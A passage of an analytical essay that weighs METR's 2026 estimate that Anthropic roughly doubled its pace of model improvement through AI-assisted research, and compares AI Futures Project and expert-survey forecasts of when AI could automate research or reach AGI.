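METR made a broader assessment while working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

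Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. One possible reason is that earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models.

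Outsiders cannot check the most important step, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up therefore depends heavily on METR's judgment.

Faster progress alone would not show that AI was improving itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier acceleration of about 90% in April 2024, around the time of the rise of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. A new method can apparently raise the pace of progress by nearly as much as METR estimates for Anthropic.

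If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and computing power for training. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive.
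3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary gain is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelvefold. Cotra compares it to every researcher living ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched the speed-up by hiring, no matter how many people it added. Her figure agrees with theirs, which is encouraging, but hers depends on a simple model, and people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

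A tenfold gain that only doubles progress also indicates how strong the bottlenecks are, but not whether r is above 1. Even if r were 0.5, a large one-time increase in research labor would speed up progress for a while before the pace fell back. Better evidence that r is above 1 would be a pace that kept rising after AI had taken over nearly all the research, without faster growth in computing power. Anthropic has not reached that point, since people still do part of its research.

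### Forecasts for 2027 and 2050

The METR estimate was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project revised its forecast in November. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Under even their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up that large by then had been less than 4%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

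They used several methods to estimate when AI could replace a company's whole research staff:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
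| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The last three methods do not count any further acceleration from automation, so the real date could be earlier than their estimates. But all four depend largely on recent data from one company. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution, or Anthropic's staff have overestimated their own gains, several of these dates would be too early.

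The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. On speed, it cites a simple model by Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. That condition is the same threshold, so the model is not independent evidence that AI will cross it.

A panel of experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave much later dates in a survey from April and May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The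 median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. If they did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25). The AI Futures Project gives a higher probability that AI will outperform the very best people by a date more than a decade earlier. The different definitions therefore make the disagreement larger, although the survey's cost limit and its requirement that most panelists agree could make its date somewhat later.

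The panel answered about six months before METR published its assessment, and progress was already faster than one of the panel's forecasts implied. The panel expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 or 3.5 hours with 80% reliability. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

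Neither forecast is a reference class forecast of the kind Flyvbjerg recommends. The AI Futures Project extends trends that are mostly about a year old and models how automation would change them, so it barely uses base rates from earlier technologies. The panelists could use any method to reach an overall judgment. Their later dates would be natural for people who gave weight to how slowly technologies have changed the economy, but the published medians don't show how many panelists did.

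The forecasters' track record is another outside view. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months generally took six to 18. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but one 18-month period of unusually rapid progress is too little evidence to tell by how much.
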